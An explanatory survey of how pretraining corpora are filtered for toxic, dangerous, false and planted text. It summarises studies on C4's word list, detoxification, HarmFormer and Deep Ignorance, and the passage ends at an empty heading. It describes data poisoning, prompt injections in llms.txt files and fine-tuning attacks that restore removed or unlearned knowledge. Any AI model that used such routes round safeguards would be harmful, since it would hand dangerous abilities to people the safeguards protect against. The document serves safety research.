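# Filtering harmful and deceptive text from web-scale training data, and what distillation and differential privacy add

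## What a web corpus contains and how filters work

A large language model learns to write by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it does this on a very large collection of documents called the corpus. Most of the corpus usually comes from the web, which contains pornography, hate, guides to fraud and errors as well as encyclopedias. A filter is a rule or classifier used to select which documents or tokens to leave out of training.

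A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can also screen the model's answers, but it can't do this for copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) argue in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* that knowing and controlling the training data is the main defence for such models.

### From a crawl to a corpus

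Most open corpora are built from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawl of June 2 to June 18 collected 2.10 billion pages, or about 355 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Developers pool many crawls. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data, pooled 104 of them for the models described in *Olmo 3* (2025), which gave it 252.6 billion documents to start from.

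The first step is text extraction, in which a parser strips out menus, advertisements and page code and keeps the prose. Open-source parsers often corrupt or drop mathematics and program code, so Reflection, an AI company, wrote its own parser for the model described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The Olmo team then filtered all the pages with fast rules. It dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and finally, using a small language-detection program, pages that were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then removed exact copies, leaving 12.8 billion, and near-copies (such as the same article under a different site header), leaving 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages from within documents. By then, the team had removed about 96% of the original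 documents and had not yet scored any for quality.

Quality filtering ranks the remaining documents. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to distinguish explanations and chat-style answers from ordinary web text, scored every document with it, and sorted the pool into 24 topics with 20 quality bands each. Mixing then sets how much of each group goes into the training data. The team trained many tiny models on different mixes and chose the proportions based on how well each model predicted the answers to test questions. The resulting mix had 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages.

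Reflection's filtering followed much the same stages. Removing near-duplicates cut the English web pages from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion, hand-built rules cut them to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut them to 6.7 trillion.

Harm filtering is a small part of web-corpus filtering. Of the steps for processing web pages in the main text of *Olmo 3*, only the blocklist of adult sites targets harmful content. *CuraWeb* (2026), a project to build a better English web corpus, uses a similar blacklist of spam and adult domains, which removed 5.5% of the documents that remained after deduplication. For *Dolma* (2024), an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, a classifier checked the text itself for harmful content, using pairs of neighbouring words, and marked 1.01% of the data for removal.

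Finished corpora now run to tens of trillions of tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) 20.7 trillion, Reflection's report 23.8 trillion, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) about 27 trillion. These totals can include repeats. Reflection had 13.7 trillion unique tokens and trained its model on them 1.7 times on average. Not every developer filters from scratch. About 70% of the Motif 3 corpus came from collections published by the chip company NVIDIA, so Motif's developers largely inherited NVIDIA's choices about what to keep and what to remove.

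### Four kinds of unwanted text

People want to remove at least four kinds of content from a corpus: abusive language, dangerous knowledge, false statements, and text planted to manipulate models. A test that detects one kind will often miss the others.

Mendu, Yenala, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, call a page "toxic" if it promotes a harm and "topical" if it only discusses one, as a history of riots or a suicide-prevention leaflet does. They used GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, to classify a million pages each from Common Crawl and from C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned corpora made from it. Toxic pages made up 4.1% of the Common Crawl sample, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb. FineWeb's figure is surprising because the corpus had been through a good deal of cleaning. It had less than half of Common Crawl's share of toxic sexual material, but a larger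 share of pages encouraging self-harm (1.6% against 0.9%). Quality filters mostly look for good prose, and a well-written page can still promote harm.

These percentages depend heavily on how each study defines and detects harmful text. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite an earlier study by Luccioni and Viviano that found hate speech on 2 to 6% of Common Crawl pages, while Mendu and colleagues put toxic hate and violence at 0.2%. The studies used different definitions, and the earlier one relied on keywords, which also catch pages that merely mention the subject. These differences explain the gap, rather than a tenfold drop in online hate over four years. The 4.1% total also includes health disinformation and guides to buying drugs, so it doesn't measure abuse alone.

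The effect of this text on a model is harder to establish. Mendu and colleagues had six pretrained models continue 10,376 openings taken from web pages. The results were toxic 76% of the time with toxic openings, 12% with topical openings and about 10% with safe ones. The 76% is less striking than it looks because the judge read the opening and continuation together, so the other two figures are more informative. The team did not train any models on cleaned data, so these results don't show how much a filter would have helped.

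A filter for dangerous knowledge has to judge what a reader could do with a page, because tone doesn't indicate whether the page is dangerous. A laboratory protocol for growing a virus may be courteous, accurate and written for students, and a quality classifier may well put it in the top band. Much of this material is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, and telling a worrying page from a routine one takes a person or model that knows the biology.

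A false statement can also be polite and harmless in tone, and catching it requires checking the page against outside evidence. Most pipelines do not check for factual accuracy. *CORTEX* (2026) compares several in a table and marks C4 and DCLM, another widely used corpus, as not assessing it. The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash, however, fine-tuned (trained further, on a smaller dataset) models from the Qwen family to score each document for factual accuracy, among other things. Such a scorer presumably relies on what it learned in its own pretraining, which makes it weakest on obscure or recent claims.

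Poisoning is planting text in a corpus to change what a model does. Whether a page counts as poisoning depends on who put it there and why, which may not be evident from the page itself. Altemir Marinas and colleagues point to "Pravda", a Moscow-based network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and flooded search results and web crawlers with pro-Kremlin material. Deduplication removes exact copies of such articles but leaves reworded ones. Some sites now also publish files named llms.txt for language models to read. Common Crawl examined 584,107 of these files and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system that reads them. The injections target models in use, but crawlers collect them too.

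### Word lists, classifiers and prompted models

The simplest filter is a word list. It drops a document that contains any listed words, or more than a set number of them. It runs on ordinary processors and takes very little compute, but it does not take into account how the words are used.

A small classifier learns from examples labelled by people or other models. It scores each document, and the filter removes those that score above a chosen threshold. The classifiers that need the least compute, such as fastText, which several of these pipelines use, rely on little more than which words and short phrases occur. Bigger ones are neural networks that process the words in order, usually up to a fixed length.

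The third option is to have a large general-purpose model judge a page according to written instructions. Of the three, only this one can follow a long argument or recognize that a page quotes something in order to criticize it. But it takes far too much compute to run on everything. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and reading takes about two. Reflection's model uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token. A filter model of that size, reading the 52.7 trillion tokens that Reflection had left after deduplication (not counting non-English pages), would need about three quarters as much compute as pretraining the model itself.

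*FLUX* (2026) describes the choice among model-based filters as depending on how developers prioritize compute, tokens kept, and quality. In practice, developers mostly use large models to label training data for small classifiers. Reflection prompted a strong model to label several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, then trained a small classifier on those labels to score the rest. The small classifier also learns the strong model's mistakes. The Olmo team used prompted models directly, but only on its collection of PDFs, to look for sensitive personal information. One model read only the first page of each PDF, and another read only the first 5,000 characters.

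Filters can also work in sequence. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment in removing knowledge of biological threats, used a word list to select documents for a small classifier to check. The most thorough version of the filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. A lighter version, which applied only the word list to the main pretraining data, used 0.61%. The share would be smaller for a larger model, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model.

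### Precision, recall and rare documents

Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removed. When unwanted documents are rare, a filter can have high recall but very low precision.

An invented example: a corpus has one billion documents, and 0.1% of them, one million, are harmful. The filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, meaning that it removes 1% of harmless documents by mistake. It removes 950,000 harmful documents and misses 50,000. It also removes 1% of the other 999 million, which is about 10 million harmless documents. Precision is therefore about 9%. In general, with $p$ for the harmful share of the corpus, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

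$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

and when $p$ is tiny, $f$ decides almost everything.

Whether 9% is bad depends on where the filter's mistakes fall, and they cluster around its subject. If the invented corpus held 20 million legitimate pages on medicine and biology, and a filter for dangerous biology made all ten million of its mistakes there, it would remove half of those pages. If the mistakes were instead spread randomly across the corpus, a developer who had already discarded 96% of a crawl might accept losing another 1%. Quality rules have a similar effect. Reflection ran a standard set of them over the mathematics, code and science pages it had decided to keep, and found that they would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each field.

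The harm from the 50,000 missed documents also depends on whether someone planted them. Removing 95% of ordinary abusive text probably improves the model, but an attacker who planted documents may need fewer than 50,000 to succeed.

Very low false-positive rates are possible for some targets. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.06% would raise precision in the invented example from 9% to about 61%. Reflection reached 0.06% with two filters for pages scanned from PDFs, one for blank pages and one for pages on which the transcription software had got stuck repeating itself. Because such pages are rare, the team oversampled likely cases for its test and then reweighted the results to match the true proportions. For blank pages, which are about the easiest target for a filter, precision was 98.2% and recall was 96.5%. For repetition, precision was 89.5% and recall was 92.0%.

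Harm is harder. Mendu and colleagues tested several filters on whole web pages:

| Filter | Graded against | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, a public toxicity-scoring service | human experts | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Their prompt, run on GPT-4o | human experts | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| The same prompt, run on Gemma 2 27B | human experts | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| HateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier | the GPT-4o prompt | 0.63 | 0.29 |
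| HarmFormer, their own small classifier | the GPT-4o prompt | 0.88 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data for HarmFormer, so the scores of 0.88 and 0.81 in the last row measure how well HarmFormer reproduces GPT-4o's judgments. The third row shows that a filter's performance depends on the model as well as the prompt. The team had tuned the prompt's wording for GPT-4o, and another model given the same prompt found less than a quarter of the toxic pages.

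The precision figures also can't be assumed to hold for a web crawl, because toxic pages were much more common in the test set. Human experts labelled 491 pages, and about a third were toxic, compared with about 4% of Common Crawl. If the GPT-4o prompt made errors at the same rates on Common Crawl, its precision would drop from 87% to about 35–40%. The real figure is likely higher, because the 491 pages include an unusual number of hard topical cases, while a random web page is more often something easier to classify, such as a shop.

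### The state of belief in 2024

Before the large filtering experiments, experts were fairly pessimistic about filtering. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) judged existing methods insufficient. Most relied on hand-written rules or narrowly trained classifiers, which they argued were too simple to remove all undesirable text, even in principle, because harm often depends on context. These methods also disproportionately removed text from and about marginalized groups, and made models worse at the language those groups use. Anwar and colleagues suggested using suitably prompted large models as filters, and rewriting harmful text or adding new text to offset it. They did not expect any of this to solve the whole problem, since a corpus that left out slavery or genocide would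 misrepresent history.

The results from *Towards Safer Pretraining* a year later partly support that verdict. Reading in context helps, since GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages and Perspective API found 51%. But GPT-4o's recall on hate and violence was only 61%. The team traced the problem to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it, which is the kind of contextual case the survey described. However, removing *all* undesirable text is a very high bar, and a filter that falls short of it may still remove enough to change what the model can do or tends to do. The only way to find out is to train the model, and the survey noted that the effects of filtering had received little study.

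Two other techniques address problems that filters leave behind. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Anwar and colleagues tentatively suggested it for dealing with unwanted capabilities that a model has already acquired, including ones nobody has identified. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome only slightly. It is meant to limit a single document's influence on a model, which can be strong enough to let people extract the document's text. In 2021 work cited by Altemir Marinas and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2's training text just by querying the model.

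## C4 and the cost of filtering by offensive words

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, was an early attempt to keep offensive text out of web training data. Google built it from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Most of its rules removed text that wasn't ordinary English prose, such as lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. One rule, aimed at offensive content, dropped every page that contained any word from a public list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list included slurs, but also the word "sex". It was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a false alarm removes one suggestion instead of a whole page.

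### What the word list removed

Google released scripts for recreating C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) produced versions with and without the word-list filter and compared them. The filter had removed 30 million of 395 million pages (about 8%) and 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (about 21%). The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

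The team sorted a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms the team checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a small sample the team read by hand, most pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, which the list was meant to remove. But 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither, and several of those were about same-sex marriage or dating.

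The losses also varied by dialect, which the team estimated from each page's words using a statistical model. The word list removed 42% of the pages the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents after filtering. The model was trained on tweets and may have classed some pages as African American English because of the same slang that got them removed. That would inflate the 42%, but it probably doesn't explain a nearly sevenfold gap. Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to filter web corpora at all.

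The list doesn't seem to have reduced hate much, either. In the page counts from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, toxic sexual material made up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4, while toxic hate and violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4. C4's other rules and the different crawl dates also affect these figures, so the whole fall in sexual material can't be attributed to the list. Still, matching explicit words would be expected to remove more sexual material than hate, since a page can easily be hateful without using slurs.

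### Training on detoxified text

The audit examined the corpus but not how such filtering affected a model. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, and three more on versions of C4 that they had filtered further with Perspective API. Perspective scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader is to find it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

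The team tested each model on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 openings taken from web text. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of each opening. The last three columns of the table give the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

| Removed documents scoring above | Share of C4 kept | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
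| no further filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

These drops are large, but the thresholds were very strict. Only 0.6% of C4's documents had a Perspective score of 0.5 or higher (rated more likely toxic than not), and even the mildest filter removed about 25 times that many.

Screening the outputs worked better than any of the data filters. The team had the unfiltered model generate up to four continuations and stop at the first one that a separate classifier passed, which cut the rates to 31%, 5% and 1%. But this can't protect an open-weight model.

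Human raters agreed with Perspective that the filtered models were less toxic, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the automatic score further might therefore have removed very little abuse.

The strictest filter also made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Prediction error rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, which is roughly what the filter is meant to do, but it also rose by 7% on the least toxic.

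Filtering also affected the model's predictions unevenly across gender, ethnicity and dialect. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about actresses. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and predictions for it worsened the most. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar result with other methods, including fine-tuning on non-toxic text. It attributes this to detoxification methods often treating the dialect itself, or the mention of a minority, as a sign of toxicity.

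Some of the apparent bias came from the measuring tool. Perspective rated the filtered model's replies to African American English as toxic more often than its replies to White-aligned English (22% against 14%), but human raters found no clear difference in a sample of 100 per group. The uneven prediction losses are stronger evidence of harm because they don't depend on Perspective's scores of the outputs.

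### Quality filters and toxicity filters

By 2023 most developers were also filtering for quality, but nobody had published a careful comparison of toxicity and quality filters. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, several of them on C4 without its word-list filter. They filtered for toxicity with Perspective, and for quality with a classifier that Google had used for its own models. The classifier gives higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the least toxic or the highest-quality text. They then fine-tuned each model on a range of question-answering tasks.

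| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, mild (threshold 0.9) | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, strict (threshold 0.3) | 61% | −2.7 |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7 |
| Quality, mild (threshold 0.975) | 91% | +2.5 |
| Quality, strict (threshold 0.7) | 46% | +0.7 |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1 |

A one-point difference may be noise, because the 28 models are spread over so many settings. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity filtering may have hurt performance only because it left less text. The strict quality filter is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because it removed more than half the data and scores still rose slightly.

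Models trained with strict toxicity filtering generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognizing toxicity, even after fine-tuning for the task. The inverse toxicity filter gave the best recognition on every test set. A corpus cleaned of abuse is therefore a poor starting point for the language models that platforms use for moderation. Training the moderation model and the chat model on different corpora can avoid this trade-off, and Longpre and colleagues recommend fitting the filter to the model's purpose.

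Quality filtering improved recognition by about 2% but made models write more toxic text. Part of the reason may be that high-quality text is toxic more often than one would guess. In the corpora studied, highly toxic documents had better prose on average than mildly toxic ones, and books scored high on both quality and profanity. But this doesn't explain why removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output. Whatever the cause, adding a quality filter can undo some of a toxicity filter's effect.

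### Separating harmful pages from pages about harm

Many of these losses came from filters that removed pages because of their subject or vocabulary. HarmFormer, the classifier from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, is designed to avoid this. It rates a page as safe, topical or toxic under each of five headings (hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm), so a filter can drop the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

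The team trained HarmFormer on 253,000 pages labeled by GPT-4o, and the labels mattered more than the model's design. HateBERT had an F1 score (a single figure combining precision and recall) of 0.39 on the team's test pages. Retraining it on GPT-4o's labels raised its score to 0.81, close to HarmFormer's 0.85.

HarmFormer does well on toxic sexual content, with precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.88. On hate and violence, its precision is only 0.59 and its recall 0.44. Most of its false alarms there are reports of hateful acts or statements, which GPT-4o also had trouble with. A lot of writing about minorities probably falls into the same group, so the old problem is smaller but still exists. On 1,680 short texts from a public OpenAI test set, whose labels weren't produced with the team's prompt, HarmFormer found 84% of the toxic ones against Perspective's 55%, but its precision was lower,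 at 0.64 against 0.82. *Towards Safer Pretraining* has no test by dialect, so it is unclear whether HarmFormer would repeat the pattern of 2021.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

A more radical response is to keep some toxic text, or even add it, and rely on later training to control the model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make the case for this. Their argument starts from how a model represents concepts internally. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activations, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so directions overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other,

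$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. In a toy model with twelve features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and the overlap dropped as they became more common. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen very little of it will have a blurred concept of it, and pushing the model away from that concept will disturb other things too.

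To test this on language models, the team trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25%. The team then tried to reduce toxicity in several ways, including steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The table shows toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen (statements about minority groups) and RealToxicityPrompts, along with the model's prediction error on ordinary web text.

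| Treatment | Training data | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | with 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | C4 only | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | with 10% 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | C4 only | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Medium steering | with 10% 4chan | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| DPO | C4 only | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
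| DPO | with 10% 4chan | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model is clearly worse when untreated, but clearly better after weak steering or DPO, at almost the same prediction error. The advantage is less consistent under heavier steering. At errors of 2.85 and 2.88, the 4chan model does much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan data improved the results of ordinary supervised fine-tuning by only about two points. For steering, the benefit peaked at 10% and then shrank.

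Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 automatically optimized prompts meant to force harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. With only 200 prompts, a gap of that size could be due to chance. Strong steering also raised the 4chan model's prediction error to 3.23, so the comparison makes that model look better than it is.

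The paper calls its answer to whether developers should filter toxic data "definitive", which is too strong. The models were small and were trained on between 20 and 26 billion tokens, about a thousandth of a large current corpus. The 4chan models were also trained on more text overall and on a second kind of source, so some of the gain may come from exposure to informal forum writing. The DPO result is still the best reason to take the idea seriously, because DPO is a common final step in training chat models.

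The bigger limit is that all of the benefit comes from the later treatment, and anyone with an open-weight copy can switch off steering or retrain the model, which risks bringing back the more toxic behavior. The argument also applies poorly to dangerous knowledge. Learning about abuse can help a model avoid it, and a lapse gives the user no new ability. But if a model has learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, anyone who gets past its training could gain that ability.

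### Unsafe images from safe training data

Even a perfect filter might not be enough if a model can build harmful outputs from harmless parts. The best evidence comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on roughly eight million captioned images, varying only the share of unsafe ones, such as nudity and violence. Each version produced 10,000 images, nine-tenths of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. The share of unsafe outputs was 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% when 1.2% were, and 16.6% when none were. On harmless prompts, around 1% of each version's outputs were unsafe.

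Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four safety classifiers flagged, in case the filter had missed some unsafe ones, and the rate fell only to 13.6%. Training on real photographs and other web images instead of computer-generated ones raised it to 23.1%. They then tested the text encoder, a separately trained component that turns the prompt into numbers and that the image filter didn't affect. An encoder trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6%, but deleting the unsafe direction from the standard encoder's output didn't help. They conclude by elimination that the image model itself probably combines safe elements into unsafe pictures, though they didn't observe it doing so. Fine-tuning the cleanest model on entirely safe images raised its rate from 16.6% to 25.3%, possibly because it got better at drawing everything.

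Abusive text probably works the same way. A model that has learned the names of groups and everyday words for stupid and dirty can combine them into an insult when given a hostile prompt. The 2021 DeepMind results fit this. A model trained without any document that scored above 0.05 for toxicity still produced at least one high-scoring continuation of toxic prompts 41% of the time.

Technical knowledge is harder to assemble from parts. The image results are weak evidence for this. Nudity and sexual content, which depend on having seen specific things, closely followed the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm did not. A laboratory protocol depends much more on specific facts, and a model can't recombine facts it never saw. It might work some of them out from permitted textbooks, though, and a model that reasons well would do this better than the small models in these experiments.

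## Deep Ignorance and the removal of biological threat knowledge

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. The work came from EleutherAI (a non-profit that publishes open-weight models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained models from scratch with and without text on the subject, then tried to teach the filtered models the omitted material. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, while other open experiments of the time used models with fewer than two billion.

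### Building the filter

The Deep Ignorance team used the biology part of WMDP instead of real weapons information. WMDP is a public multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. Its developers had also collected 24,453 papers on the same subjects, including the ones they wrote the questions from, and 66,360 papers on general biology. The team built its filter to tell these two sets apart.

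The filter starts with a word list. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the threat papers, then removed those unrelated to biological risk in a second pass. The team kept a term only if threat papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The final 6,178 terms ranged from the names of obscure viruses to "bioinformatics". The filter flagged any document containing two or more of them, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

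A small neural classifier called ModernBERT can then check the flagged documents. The team trained it on 198,184 examples. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear in a lecture or an exam, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added web pages that Llama had labelled. Running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the training compute. About two-thirds of that went to Llama's labelling and the rewriting, and most of the rest to checking the corpus.

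On a test set of papers and web pages, the word list found 98% of the threat documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat documents. That share was probably much lower in the pretraining data. In one version of the filter, the classifier removed only the flagged documents it rated more likely than not to contain threat knowledge, which were 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If those ratings were roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the word list flagged were harmless.

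The team accepted this because it preferred removing too much to missing something. For its main experiments, it set the classifier to remove any flagged document scoring above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The removed documents included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave.

### Training with and without the subject

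The team trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text from the DCLM corpus, then on a final 50 billion tokens. Half of the final phase was more web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia and instruction-following examples. The team included more scientific text than usual so that the unfiltered model would have plenty of biological threat knowledge for filtering to remove.

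The "strong filter" used only the word list and dropped every document it flagged, removing 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak filter" did the same in pretraining but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96% of documents. The team replaced the removed documents with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same.

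All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, with a little text repeated for the filtered models to reach that total. Differences in their scores therefore can't come from the amount of training text, a possibility Longpre and colleagues couldn't fully rule out.

### Repairing the test

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 four-option questions, so random guessing scores 25%. But Deep Ignorance found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. A model could therefore do fairly well without knowing any biology, which would make it seem that a successful filter had failed.

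To find questions that models could answer from the answer options alone, the team tested three other models without showing them the questions. The models still scored between 50% and 55%. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, leaving 868.

The team also made a version of the test that gives the model only the question, without the list of options. They measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusting for length. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those with answers like "all of the above", which make no sense without the other options.

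Dropping the 405 questions that gave away their answers lowered both models' scores substantially. The unfiltered model scored 73% on those questions and 43% on the rest. The weak-filter model scored 57% and 34% respectively, so it could still do well on the dropped questions even after filtering.

### What the filtered models knew

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two repaired tests and on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), followed by the average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading. The last row shows a version that used the classifier in both phases.

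| Model | Threat test, options shown | Threat test, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, they still scored nine or ten points above guessing, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead. The remaining lead may come from ruling out implausible options, which takes some general biology but no threat knowledge, though the scores alone can't show that this explains all of it.

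The filter might also have removed exam-style text, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 practice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the threat test when the answer options were shown, and the gap between them stayed the same.

Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak-filter model had a higher average score, but nearly all of the gain came from a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Scores on that test were unstable, and the practice documents alone raised them by eight to ten points, so the higher average isn't good evidence that filtering helps.

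Using the classifier in both phases worked nearly as well as dropping every flagged document, which suggests the team could have kept much of the harmless text.

These scores are weak evidence of how useful a filtered model would be to a vaccine researcher. To test harmless biology separately, the team used high-school and college questions. It left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the threat test, but these are the legitimate fields where such a filter is most likely to damage the model's knowledge.

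### Retraining on the removed subject

Filtering had no clear advantage over existing methods until someone tampered with the models. Deep Ignorance compared it with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge). Circuit breaking adds a small set of weights that scramble the model's internal activations when it processes text on the forbidden subject. The paper also tested a variant that trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations meant to draw out the unwanted knowledge. On the threat test, these methods did slightly better than filtering when the answer options were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden.

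The team then fine-tuned all the models on the threat papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The longest earlier attack of this kind that the team found ran for 3,000 steps. The models protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's original level early in this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below that level at the end.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the threat test.

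The likely explanation is that unlearning mostly leaves the facts in the model's weights and keeps the model from outputting them. Almost any further training that changes the weights can disrupt this suppression. A filtered model doesn't contain the facts, so anyone who wants to add them has to find text that includes them and train the model on it long enough for it to learn them. This takes more work when more knowledge is missing.

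Filtering isn't always much harder to undo than unlearning, though. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, although filtering individual tokens was much harder to undo.

The filtered models did learn from the threat papers, though more slowly, so the University of Oxford's announcement (2025) claimed more than the experiment supports. It quoted Stephen Casper, a lead author, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In its own post about *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI is more careful. It claims resistance to tampering rather than robustness, and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training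 on good data.

The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the models had originally trained on, and the team acknowledges that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run several thousand more. It expects finding suitable text to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than these harmless substitutes. This is plausible, but the team didn't test how much an attacker could achieve with less or worse data.

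### Tests in 2026

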